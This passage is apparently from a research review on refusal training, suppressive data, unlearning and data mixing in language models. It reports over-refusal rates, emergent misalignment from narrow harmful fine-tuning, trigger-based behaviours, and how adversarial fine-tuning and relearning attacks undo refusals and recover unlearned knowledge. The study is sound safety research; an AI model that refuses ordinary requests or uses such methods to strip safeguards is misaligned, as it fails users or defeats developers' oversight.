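After training on 256 bare refusals, the model already declined nearly all the harmful requests, so the next 1,800 mostly suppressed helpful answers. Training on reasons alone worked about as well against harmful requests and caused much less over-refusal. On a second set of harmful requests, the model trained on 256 reasons complied 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the model trained on bare refusals. But on four harder safety benchmarks, it gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained on bare refusals.

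The likely explanation is that reasons are specific to the request. An apology fits both a question about counterfeiting money and a question about balloons, but an explanation that counterfeiting is illegal fits only the first. Kim and Kim's model answered 80% of the harmless requests when the reasons explicitly named the requested action, and 66% when the reasons were vaguer.

Developers can also use suppressive examples to reduce over-refusal, by pairing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues used 248 such examples in place of about 22,000 general ones. Refusals of grade-school math problems fell from 96% to 1%, while the rate of unsafe responses on one benchmark rose from 1% to 8%. Refusing 96% of math problems is extreme, so ordinary refusal training probably leaves less room for improvement. With the 248 examples, the model still refused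 59% of the prompts on the hardest over-refusal test.

Training on only ten examples also causes over-refusal. The models that Xie and colleagues trained this way answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 100% before. For one dataset, the model trained on the full version answered 81% of the harmless requests, while the model trained on the ten-example version answered 44%. The full dataset includes harmless requests and teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful, while the ten examples were all harmful requests.

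Refusal training can damage other abilities too. After training on 1,000 short refusals, s1.1-7B's average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58% to 19%. When Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the refusals in its own words before training, accuracy fell only to 49%, and the average rate of safe responses was 96% instead of almost 100%. The rewritten refusals had nearly the same content, so much of the damage came from training on text that the model wouldn't have written itself.

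### What later fine-tuning can undo

Later fine-tuning can weaken refusal, sometimes nearly removing it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on harmful data reduced the probability that a response opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Applying the paper's defense during that fine-tuning recovered 63% to 83% of the drop.

Pham and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also erode safety training. Consistent with this, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses were safe, compared with 38% of s1.1-7B's.

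Fine-tuning can erode refusals even when the data is harmless, such as math problems. Unlike harmful data, math problems can't teach a model dangerous content, so a model that gives more harmful answers after training on them must be using knowledge it already had. Refusal examples had only made the model less likely to use that knowledge.

The example with invented values leads to the same conclusion, because training moved the logits for refusing and complying apart by 4, and later training can move them back. A high refusal rate is therefore evidence of how a model behaves after its latest training, not what it can do. Developers who fine-tune a model have reason to measure refusal again afterward, even if none of their data is about safety. If they are concerned about what the model knows, they would need to remove the knowledge itself, as some unlearning methods aim to do.

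## How does adding suppressive data differ from unlearning?

The goal of unlearning is to recover the model that developers would have had without certain training data. Adding suppressive data instead teaches the model something new that competes with the unwanted behavior. Both methods can lower a test score by the same amount, but they often leave different knowledge in the model, and the difference may show only after further training.

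### Four ways to lower the same behavior

Suppose a set F of training examples promotes a behavior f. A developer can delete F and retrain, subtract the estimated effect of F from the finished model's parameters, train the model to predict F worse, or add a set S of suppressive examples. In the table, N is the number of training examples, η is a step size, and ∇L(F) and ∇L(S) are the summed loss gradients of the two sets.

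| Method | Estimated change in the parameters | First-order change in f |
|---|---|---|
| Delete F and retrain | (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(F) | −(1/N) · Σ I(z) over F |
| Subtract the estimated effect of F | (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(F) | −(1/N) · Σ I(z) over F |
| Raise the loss on F | η · ∇L(F) | η · ∇f · ∇L(F) |
| Add S and retrain | −(1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(S) | (1/N) · Σ I(s) over S |

Examples in F have positive influence scores and examples in S have negative ones, so f falls in every row. The first row treats deletion as changing each example's weight by −1/N, as *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) does in its derivation.

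The test measures the parameter change only along ∇f, so two changes with the same dot product with ∇f lower f equally, even if they differ in every other direction. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the log-odds that the model picks the right one are a + b, where a measures how firmly the model has stored the fact and b measures how willing it is to give right answers on the subject. At the start, a is 4 and b is 0, so the model is right 98% of the time. The table gives invented outcomes in which each method reduces the model to guessing.

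| Method | a | b | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy if b returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete F and retrain | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Subtract the estimated effect of F | 1 | −1 | 50% | 73% |
| Raise the loss on F | 2 | −2 | 50% | 88% |
| Add suppressive examples | 4 | −4 | 50% | 98% |

Raising the loss moves a and b equally, because both affect the probability of the right answer equally. Subtraction divides each movement by the curvature in that direction. Much of the other data depends on b, the model's willingness to answer, so the curvature is higher along b than along a. If it is three times as high, subtraction moves a three times as far as b. The suppressive examples here are wrong answers to other questions on the subject, and they change only b. Subtraction would leave the same model as deletion if its estimate were exact, but the estimate is rarely exact for a change this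 large.

### Subtracting an estimated effect

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) change the parameters by η · G⁻¹ · ∇L(F), where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which they approximate with K-FAC or EK-FAC. One justification for this step is the estimate of deletion in the table. Another is that the same direction results from maximizing the loss on F while limiting how far the output probabilities move on the retain set, the data on which the model should stay the same. For a small parameter change δ, half of δᵀGδ approximates that movement.

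On a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, a single step brought the model closer than earlier methods did to one that had never trained on those facts, and preserved more of its usefulness. Later fine-tuning weakened the effect, but adding the stored update again often restored it. This helps a company that controls its model's parameters, but it doesn't protect a model whose parameters are public, since other people can fine-tune it and leave out the update.

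### Raising the loss

Early unlearning methods for language models used gradient ascent, which reverses the training step on the unwanted text. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep damaging the model long after the text has become unlikely. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on a retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a built-in brake. As *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) explains, it treats the unwanted text as the rejected answer in preference tuning and leaves out the preferred one. Removing the preferred answer from the DPO loss gives, up to a constant factor,

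−log σ(−β · [log p(y) − log p₀(y)])

where y is the unwanted text. The push against y weakens as y becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is about 75 times weaker once the log-probability of y has fallen by 50.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead trains the model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a random vector, while activations on the retain set stay the same.

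None of these losses specifies how unlikely the text should become. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on one article from *The Washington Post* and one from *The New York Times*, with permission to use only the first. Deleting the *Times* article from the training data would remove only what it added, but raising the loss on it also makes the model less likely to state facts that both articles report. Gradient ascent can therefore remove more than deletion would, even though it may leave other traces of the text in the model.

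### Penalizing tokens during training

Developers can also raise the loss on unwanted text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) does this to reduce toxic language, using influence scores to choose what to penalize.

The researchers first scored whole documents, estimating the average influence of each document in a billion-token web dataset on a set of toxic completions. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

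Many high-scoring documents ranked high because of punctuation and common words, which help a model write any sentence. Most documents were also long and largely harmless, so one score per document could miss a short toxic passage or condemn everything around it. The team therefore scored each token t separately:

S(t) = −(g_toxic − g_safe) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(t)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and harmless completions. (The paper's later formulas leave out the minus sign.) A positive score means the token promotes toxic text more than harmless text.

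The team took tokens from the top 1% of scores, starting with documents that had many of them, and added the tokens next to them. They stopped at 2% of the dataset. During training, the loss rewarded the model for predicting all the other tokens and penalized it equally strongly for predicting the selected ones:

L = −Σ log p(other tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote 25 completions for each prompt. A classifier rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

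| Method | Average toxicity of the worst completion | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing documents with banned words | 0.458 | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Removing documents rated toxic | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Steering each word choice with a reward model | 0.162 | 13.8% | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

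IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, even compared with a filter that used the same classifier as the test. But IF-Guide and the filter differ both in which text they target and in what they do to it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the influence scores.

Perplexity rose by 19% for this model but only 4% for the smallest one. Applying the penalty while fine-tuning pretrained models raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still reduced toxicity by a factor of 3 to 5.

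The trained model gave toxic words almost no probability even in its intermediate layers, whereas DPO changed these predictions only in the last three layers. But the trained model could still produce toxic text. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in its activations that separates toxic from harmless prompts, and pushing the activations in the opposite direction raised the toxicity score to its maximum of 1. They conclude that the model had learned, at least in part, to suppress toxicity.

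IF-Guide penalizes tokens that promote the unwanted behavior and gives no extra weight to tokens with negative scores. It therefore works by raising the loss on the promoting tokens, so its success doesn't show that adding suppressive text would work as well.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) addresses gradient ascent's lack of a stopping point, which it calls the missing targets problem. The target loss for each forgotten example is the loss it would have under a model retrained without the set F. This is much higher than the current loss for some examples, but about the same for others because similar examples remain in the data. Gradient ascent therefore raises the loss too much on some examples and too little on others.

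Their method, datamodel matching, first predicts the outputs of the retrained model and then fine-tunes the existing model to match them. The prediction for an input x is

h(x) = current output on x − Σ βᵢ(x) over F

where βᵢ(x) is the estimated effect of including training example i on the output for x. If an example in F suppressed the right answer, its β is negative, and removing it raises the target. These effects between examples matter. When the team used only each example's effect on itself, the predictions became much worse for sets of related examples.

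Fine-tuning on the true outputs of retrained models closely matched those models, using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Fine-tuning on predicted outputs worked nearly as well. The 5% figure excludes the compute needed to estimate the β values, for which the team trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. A version that needed a thousandth of that compute was less accurate. All the experiments used small image classifiers, and training even 1,000 copies of a large language model would be impractical.

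A model can also match another model's outputs without having the same knowledge in its parameters. To check for this, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained models to match the outputs of a model that had never seen the data, then tried to teach them the missing skill. The training started either from an already trained model or from random parameters. A model that starts from random parameters has no old knowledge that could remain hidden.

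### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes a model on the suppressed subject and measures how quickly its performance returns. Fast recovery suggests the knowledge was still there, but researchers need to compare it with how fast a model learns the subject for the first time, so *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a model that never trained on the forgotten text. The paper also shows that a weak relearning attack can make every method look safe. With one optimizer, none of the models recovered anything, so the results with that optimizer can't be used to compare their robustness.

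Retraining a model on facts it has unlearned can teach it those facts again, so its recovery doesn't prove it still knew them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any recovery on the remaining facts must come from knowledge still in the model.

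In tests mainly with Llama 3 8B, gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers all left at least 88% of the original accuracy recoverable for facts learned in pretraining. For invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, less than 35% was recoverable after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Tests that use recently taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were removed, because unlearning may have hidden each one in a different way.

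Later studies found similar weaknesses. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reported that NPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test to 26%, near chance, but three passes of relearning raised it to 51%. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates.

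Models with the same test score can also respond differently to relearning attacks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared an unlearning method with and without an extra part that targets minor components of the model's activations. At checkpoints where the two versions had almost the same accuracy on the forgotten subject, the version with the extra part recovered less after the same attack.

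#### Filtering compared with unlearning

Filtering the training data has generally been more robust than unlearning in a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents on certain hazardous biology topics. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. The two approaches performed about equally well before any attack. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the removed topics, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the removed knowledge in the filtered models.

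Circuit breaking stopped a model from using information supplied in its prompt, but filtering didn't. No defense or combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with helpful text in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar advantage using medicine as a harmless stand-in. For their 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing a filter that hid individual medical tokens took 13 times as many. The token-filtered model could still be trained to refuse medical questions, and it refused them at twice the rate of the unfiltered model without refusing ordinary requests more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

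*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent. It removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column gives the increase in loss on the right answers to medical questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

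| Method | Increase in medical loss before relearning | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU looked the most effective before relearning, but its effect disappeared almost as fast as that of filtering alone. Gradient ascent during pretraining made relearning about 20 times slower than it was with filtering alone, with little change in the model's general loss. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. The advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared after longer attacks.

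These results also suggest that relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much knowledge a model has. The model trained with gradient ascent was exposed to more medical text than the model trained on filtered data, yet it relearned more slowly. Slow relearning can therefore mean that training made the subject harder to learn, even if some knowledge remains.

#### Refusal training and false documents

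Refusal training gives no more protection than unlearning against someone who can fine-tune the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone both. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes earlier work that reached the same conclusion and found that both methods mostly hide knowledge.

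Adding false information hasn't worked well either. Deeb and Roger's training on wrong answers lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, and most of the loss was reversible. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biology documents with false content and mixed them into midtraining. This slowed relearning slightly but didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects the models learned enough about the subject from the text to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

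These results concern knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, are different because a model can show them without knowing particular facts. In earlier work, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Adding examples of good behavior may therefore be better for changing tendencies, even though deletion is better for dangerous facts.

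### Could negative influence choose the data for unlearning?

No one appears to have tested whether training on the examples with the most negative EK-FAC scores makes unlearning more resistant to relearning. The closest experiment is in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares the loss gradient of an unwanted output with that of each training example. It puts the examples with the most similar gradients in the forget set and those with the most opposed gradients in the retain set. The retain-set examples have negative influence if one ignores the curvature.

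Training then raises the loss on the forget set F and lowers it on the retain set R. One step changes f by about

Δf = η · ∇f · ∇L(F) − η · ∇f · ∇L(R)

An ordinary retain set is only meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and it could raise or lower f. Here the second part of the formula also lowers f, so the method combines gradient ascent with suppressive data.

The team tested this on two models, two datasets and two unlearning losses. One dataset contained 5,000 examples in which the word "Howdy!" triggered a science-fiction answer. They kept the forget set fixed and compared the opposed examples with random ones as the retain set. The opposed examples improved forgetting in seven of the eight combinations. In four combinations, they also preserved more of the model's normal answers. In the other four, either forgetting or preservation improved while the other got worse. In the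 clearest case, the average probability a classifier gave that an answer was not science fiction rose from 47% to 91%.

This is some evidence that negative influence can help choose a retain set, but the gains were often small. The unwanted behavior also came from recent fine-tuning, which may be easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining. The comparison measured outputs immediately after unlearning, so it can't show whether the behavior was gone or only suppressed.

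*RapidUn* (2025) uses influence estimates to weight each forget and retain example. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a model until an attribution method no longer traces its answers to the forgotten data.

There are two reasons to doubt that examples with the most negative scores would work better for removing knowledge. Reweighting low-scoring examples had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention and refusal, and an output can become less likely while the model still knows the answer. A fair test would be to unlearn pretrained facts using retain sets of low-scoring, random, and merely related text, stopping each run at the same test accuracy. The next step would be to retrain each model on separate facts, as Deeb and Roger did.

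## How much suppressive data should a training mixture contain, and when?

The right share of suppressive data depends on the behavior. In fine-tuning, making 5% or 10% of the dataset suppressive often gives most of the benefit, and adding more can make a model overcautious or less safe. The best time to add it depends on what training comes later, because some pretraining text makes a pretrained model behave worse but makes the bad behavior easier to suppress in later training.

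### Displacement

Training budgets are usually fixed, so a larger share for one source means a smaller share for the others. If a source's share of the mixture rises by δ, the target behavior changes by about

Δf = δ · (I_source − I_replaced)

where I_source is the source's average influence, scaled to a unit of share, and I_replaced is the average influence of the data it replaces.

A data source can appear to suppress a behavior simply because it displaces data that promotes the behavior. Suppose a neutral source, with an influence of 0, replaces 5% of a mixture whose average influence is +0.2. The behavior then changes by 0.05 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.01. To detect this, a developer needs a control run that replaces the same 5% with unrelated text of similar length and format. The table compares the neutral source with one that has an influence of −0.3.

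| What fills the 5% | Change in behavior | Difference from the control |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text (control) | −0.010 | – |
| Neutral source | −0.010 | 0 |
| Suppressive source | −0.025 | −0.015 |

Another option is to add the source without displacing other data. This lengthens training, so the control run should add the same amount of unrelated text.

At a minimum of the training loss, the scores average zero over the whole mixture, so replacing a random 5% of it with a neutral source would change nothing. Displacement matters most when training on data that promotes the behavior stops early, as in a short round of fine-tuning on bad advice. It matters much less for the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining, which had a large effect even though they made up only about 1% of the data.

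### Benign data against emergent misalignment

Mixing ordinary helpful answers into a harmful fine-tuning set can prevent most emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, and added benign examples without removing any harmful ones. The table shows how often the models then gave misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over the four datasets.

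| Benign examples added | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 32B, random | 32B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.8% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Adding 270 random benign examples, or 5%, reduced misalignment by 88% in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one. Dilution alone should have reduced it by roughly 5%, because the harmful share of the data fell only from 100% to about 95%. The benign examples therefore suppressed the misbehavior as a group, although each figure comes from a single run per dataset.

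#### Choosing the examples

To select examples, the team compared how well aligned and misaligned models predict each benign answer:

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_aligned is the original model's average loss per token on the answer. L_misaligned is the same loss averaged over models that the team had misaligned using the other datasets. The small constant ε keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the original model's loss is very low. A high score means the misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the original model does.

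This score is similar to a search for strongly negative influence. If the loss on an example rises as the parameters move toward a misaligned model, a training step on that example should push them back. But the score can be computed without gradients, and Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates for a 7-billion-parameter model takes less than an hour on a single GPU.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which the team filtered out because training on them led to incoherent answers to general questions. In the 32B model, the refusals also seem to have made the added data less effective at preventing misalignment. With 5% added, misalignment was 11.3% when the refusals stayed in, compared with 5.2% with random examples and 4.5% after filtering left ordinary helpful answers.

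Selecting the examples affected coherence more than misalignment. In the 7B model, adding 20% random examples raised the share of incoherent answers from 18% to 30%, while adding the same number of selected examples lowered it to 13%. Random examples did not cause a similar rise in the 32B model. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so random examples may appear to reduce misalignment in the 7B model partly because they make more answers incoherent.

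#### What the added data leaves in place

The added benign examples limited how far the misbehavior spread but didn't remove its source, because the models still learned the narrow behavior in the fine-tuning data. With 5% selected examples, the 7B model gave bad medical advice about 52% of the time, the same as without them. Preserving the narrow behavior was a goal of the study, because companies that sell fine-tuning want their customers' training to work.

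Dubiński and colleagues found that such misbehavior can reappear outside the original task. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions or to a user who complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In their experiments with insecure code, raising the benign share from 10% to 80% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment only from 25.0% to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. For some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share, and repeated training runs confirmed that this wasn't noise. Developers therefore need to choose the benign share by testing models on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

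### Safety examples and their costs

The main risk of including many refusal examples is over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports this problem in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. One version was trained on many more refusals but the same 200 general examples. The general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and the model declined half of the harmless test requests. Increasing the general examples to 1,700 restored their share to 49% and reduced over-refusal to 24%.

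Menezes and colleagues then held the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varied only the amount of general data. As its share rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, but it rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request when the general share was 30% or less, and 88% to 94% of them at higher shares. They recommend 40%, but the test had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests. The increase in over-refusal at 60% amounts to two more refused requests, so the results support a broad range better than an exact optimum.

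A much smaller share of safety data can preserve refusals that a model has already learned. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixes safety examples into later fine-tuning on tasks such as math. With a mixing ratio of 0.1, OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak prompts fell from 2.94% to 1.67%. But higher ratios often made models less safe. For Llama 3, the score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the ratio approached 0.3. *GR-SAP* speculates that a large volume of added data shifts the model away from its original safety behavior.

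The quality of the examples may explain some of these reversals. In *DataRx* (2026), adding more safety data generally lowered attack success rates and raised over-refusal. But adding more examples from one dataset, BeaverTails, made the model less safe, which the paper attributes to low-quality or noisy answers.

#### Reducing over-refusal

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), like Xue and colleagues, reduced over-refusal by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The added prompts were worded like attempts to trick the model, and there were as many of them as harmful prompts. The harmful half of the data stayed the same, so displacement can't explain the result. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate for similarly worded harmless requests fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the attack success rate rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

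Benign examples seem to reduce safety less when each one closely matches a request the model should refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains models to refuse certain political requests, added checked pairs of this kind. Refusals of harmless requests near the boundary fell by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested a grid of quantities and chose 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples to prevent over-refusal.

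General data also protects a model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, and found that more general data preserved more of the models' abilities but reduced the gain in safety. At the extreme, *AutoMixAlign* (2025) trained a model only on safety preferences, and the model got a perfect score on a toxicity test but became less helpful.

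These studies recommend very different shares, partly because their models differed in how often they refused harmful requests at the start. The Manacá model refused only 1% to 3% of such requests before safety training, while the models in *GR-SAP* had already learned to refuse most of them.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

The best mixture for one stage of training can be a poor choice for the next. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, depending on the model. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of two test sets. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

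| Later treatment | No toxic data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Pretraining on the toxic posts made the model more toxic, but after every later treatment, it was less toxic than the model pretrained without them. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic data and rose beyond that. With DPO, it was lowest at 15%.

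The same 4chan post should therefore have a positive influence score if f measures the toxicity of the pretrained model and a negative score if f measures toxicity after DPO. Here DPO changes the post's effect, which is different from a score changing sign during a single stage of training. A developer who scores pretraining data on the pretrained model could remove text that would have reduced toxicity after DPO.

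#### The proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues think that toxic data gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The team defines the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for, say, politics, steering away from toxicity also changes how the model writes about politics. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

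The evidence in the language models is less direct. When a model was trained with 25% toxic data, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from its activations about 1 percentage point more accurately on average. More importantly, the model had more attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from which the classifiers could detect toxicity very well. This fits the explanation, because steering acts on such heads. But the team didn't measure entanglement in these models or change it to see whether steering improved.

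#### How far the result reaches

The result is strongest for steering. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic data was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. For supervised fine-tuning, the difference was less than 2 points. The benefit was much larger for DPO, which doesn't act on a chosen direction, so better steering can't be the whole explanation.

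The benefit may not extend to other kinds of harm. With strong steering, attacks that optimize the wording of a prompt succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on toxic data and 46% of the time against the one trained on clean data. The test used 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance. The toxic posts come from a single forum with a distinctive style, which could make them unusually easy for a model to separate from other text, while deception may not have such clear markers.

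Two other results support this conclusion. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than their baseline. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained only on safe text were less safe than models that had also seen harmful text rewritten to explain the danger.

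*No Safe Dose* (2026) is a partial counterexample from image generation. Its models produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time after training on no unsafe images, and 26.4% of the time when 10% of the training images were unsafe. Fine-tuning on attractive, safe pictures raised these rates to 25.3% and 32.2%, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This fine-tuning aimed to improve the pictures' appearance, not to remove unsafe content, so bad data may help only when a later stage targets the behavior.

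### When to add suppressive data

Sam and colleagues tested timing by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten harmful text and example refusals from the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%, using only safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, introducing this data at 20% or 60% gave the safest pretrained models. After fine-tuning on math problems, introducing it at 20% worked best.

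The best timing was different when the developers also changed how the model generates text. In some versions, they inserted a special marker into harmful text during pretraining so that the model, when generating, could drop continuations likely to lead to the marker. This worked best when the markers were there from the beginning, presumably because the model had more time to learn what they meant.

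The models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter, because more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. But the *GR-SAP* results suggest that too much safety data can do harm regardless of when it is introduced. To separate the effects of timing and amount, researchers would need to introduce the same amount of safety data at different points in training.

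#### Fading under later training

If suppressive data is added early, its effect has to last through all later training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed refusals with natural ones that respond to the particular request. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after safety training, and again after further fine-tuning on benign data.

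| Model and safety answers | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, natural | 11% | 70% |

Natural answers helped at both points, but much of the benefit faded. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they are very unlike what the model would normally write. In a related test, the gradient for a fixed refusal was about eight times as large as for a natural answer. The natural answers are also longer, so we can't tell from this test which difference matters.

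Later training tends to overwrite earlier training, which can also help developers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations, it gave misaligned answers to prompts with the Python format only 0.41% of the time. When the same kinds of data were mixed together, the rate was above 20%. The amounts of benign data may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that benign data works better after harmful data than mixed with it.

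Developers who expect others to fine-tune their model can't rely on their own safety data coming last in training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) stress-tests this case by taking a model midtrained on safety data and fine-tuning it on 10,000 general prompts and no safety prompts.

### Predicting the effect of a mixture

Testing every possible mixture would take too many training runs, so researchers try to predict the results. As the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains, a common method is to train small proxy models on different mixtures, fit a formula to their losses, and search the formula for the best shares. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several such formulas. Two of the simplest, written here for a behavior f, are

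f = w₀ + Σ wⱼhⱼ

f = c + k · exp(Σ tⱼhⱼ)

where hⱼ is the share of source j and the other letters are constants to be fitted. In the first formula, moving a share δ from source r to source s changes f by δ · (w_s − w_r), which is the displacement formula again.

In the second formula, the combined effect of two sources is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time, and c is 0. Replacing 5% of neutral data with either source A or source B lowers the rate to 14.7%, and the formula predicts a rate of 5.4% with both. Each source alone removes 25.3 percentage points, but together they can't remove 50.6, because the model only misbehaved 40% of the time. The steep early drop and long tail in the results from Kaczér and colleagues look more like this curve than a straight line.

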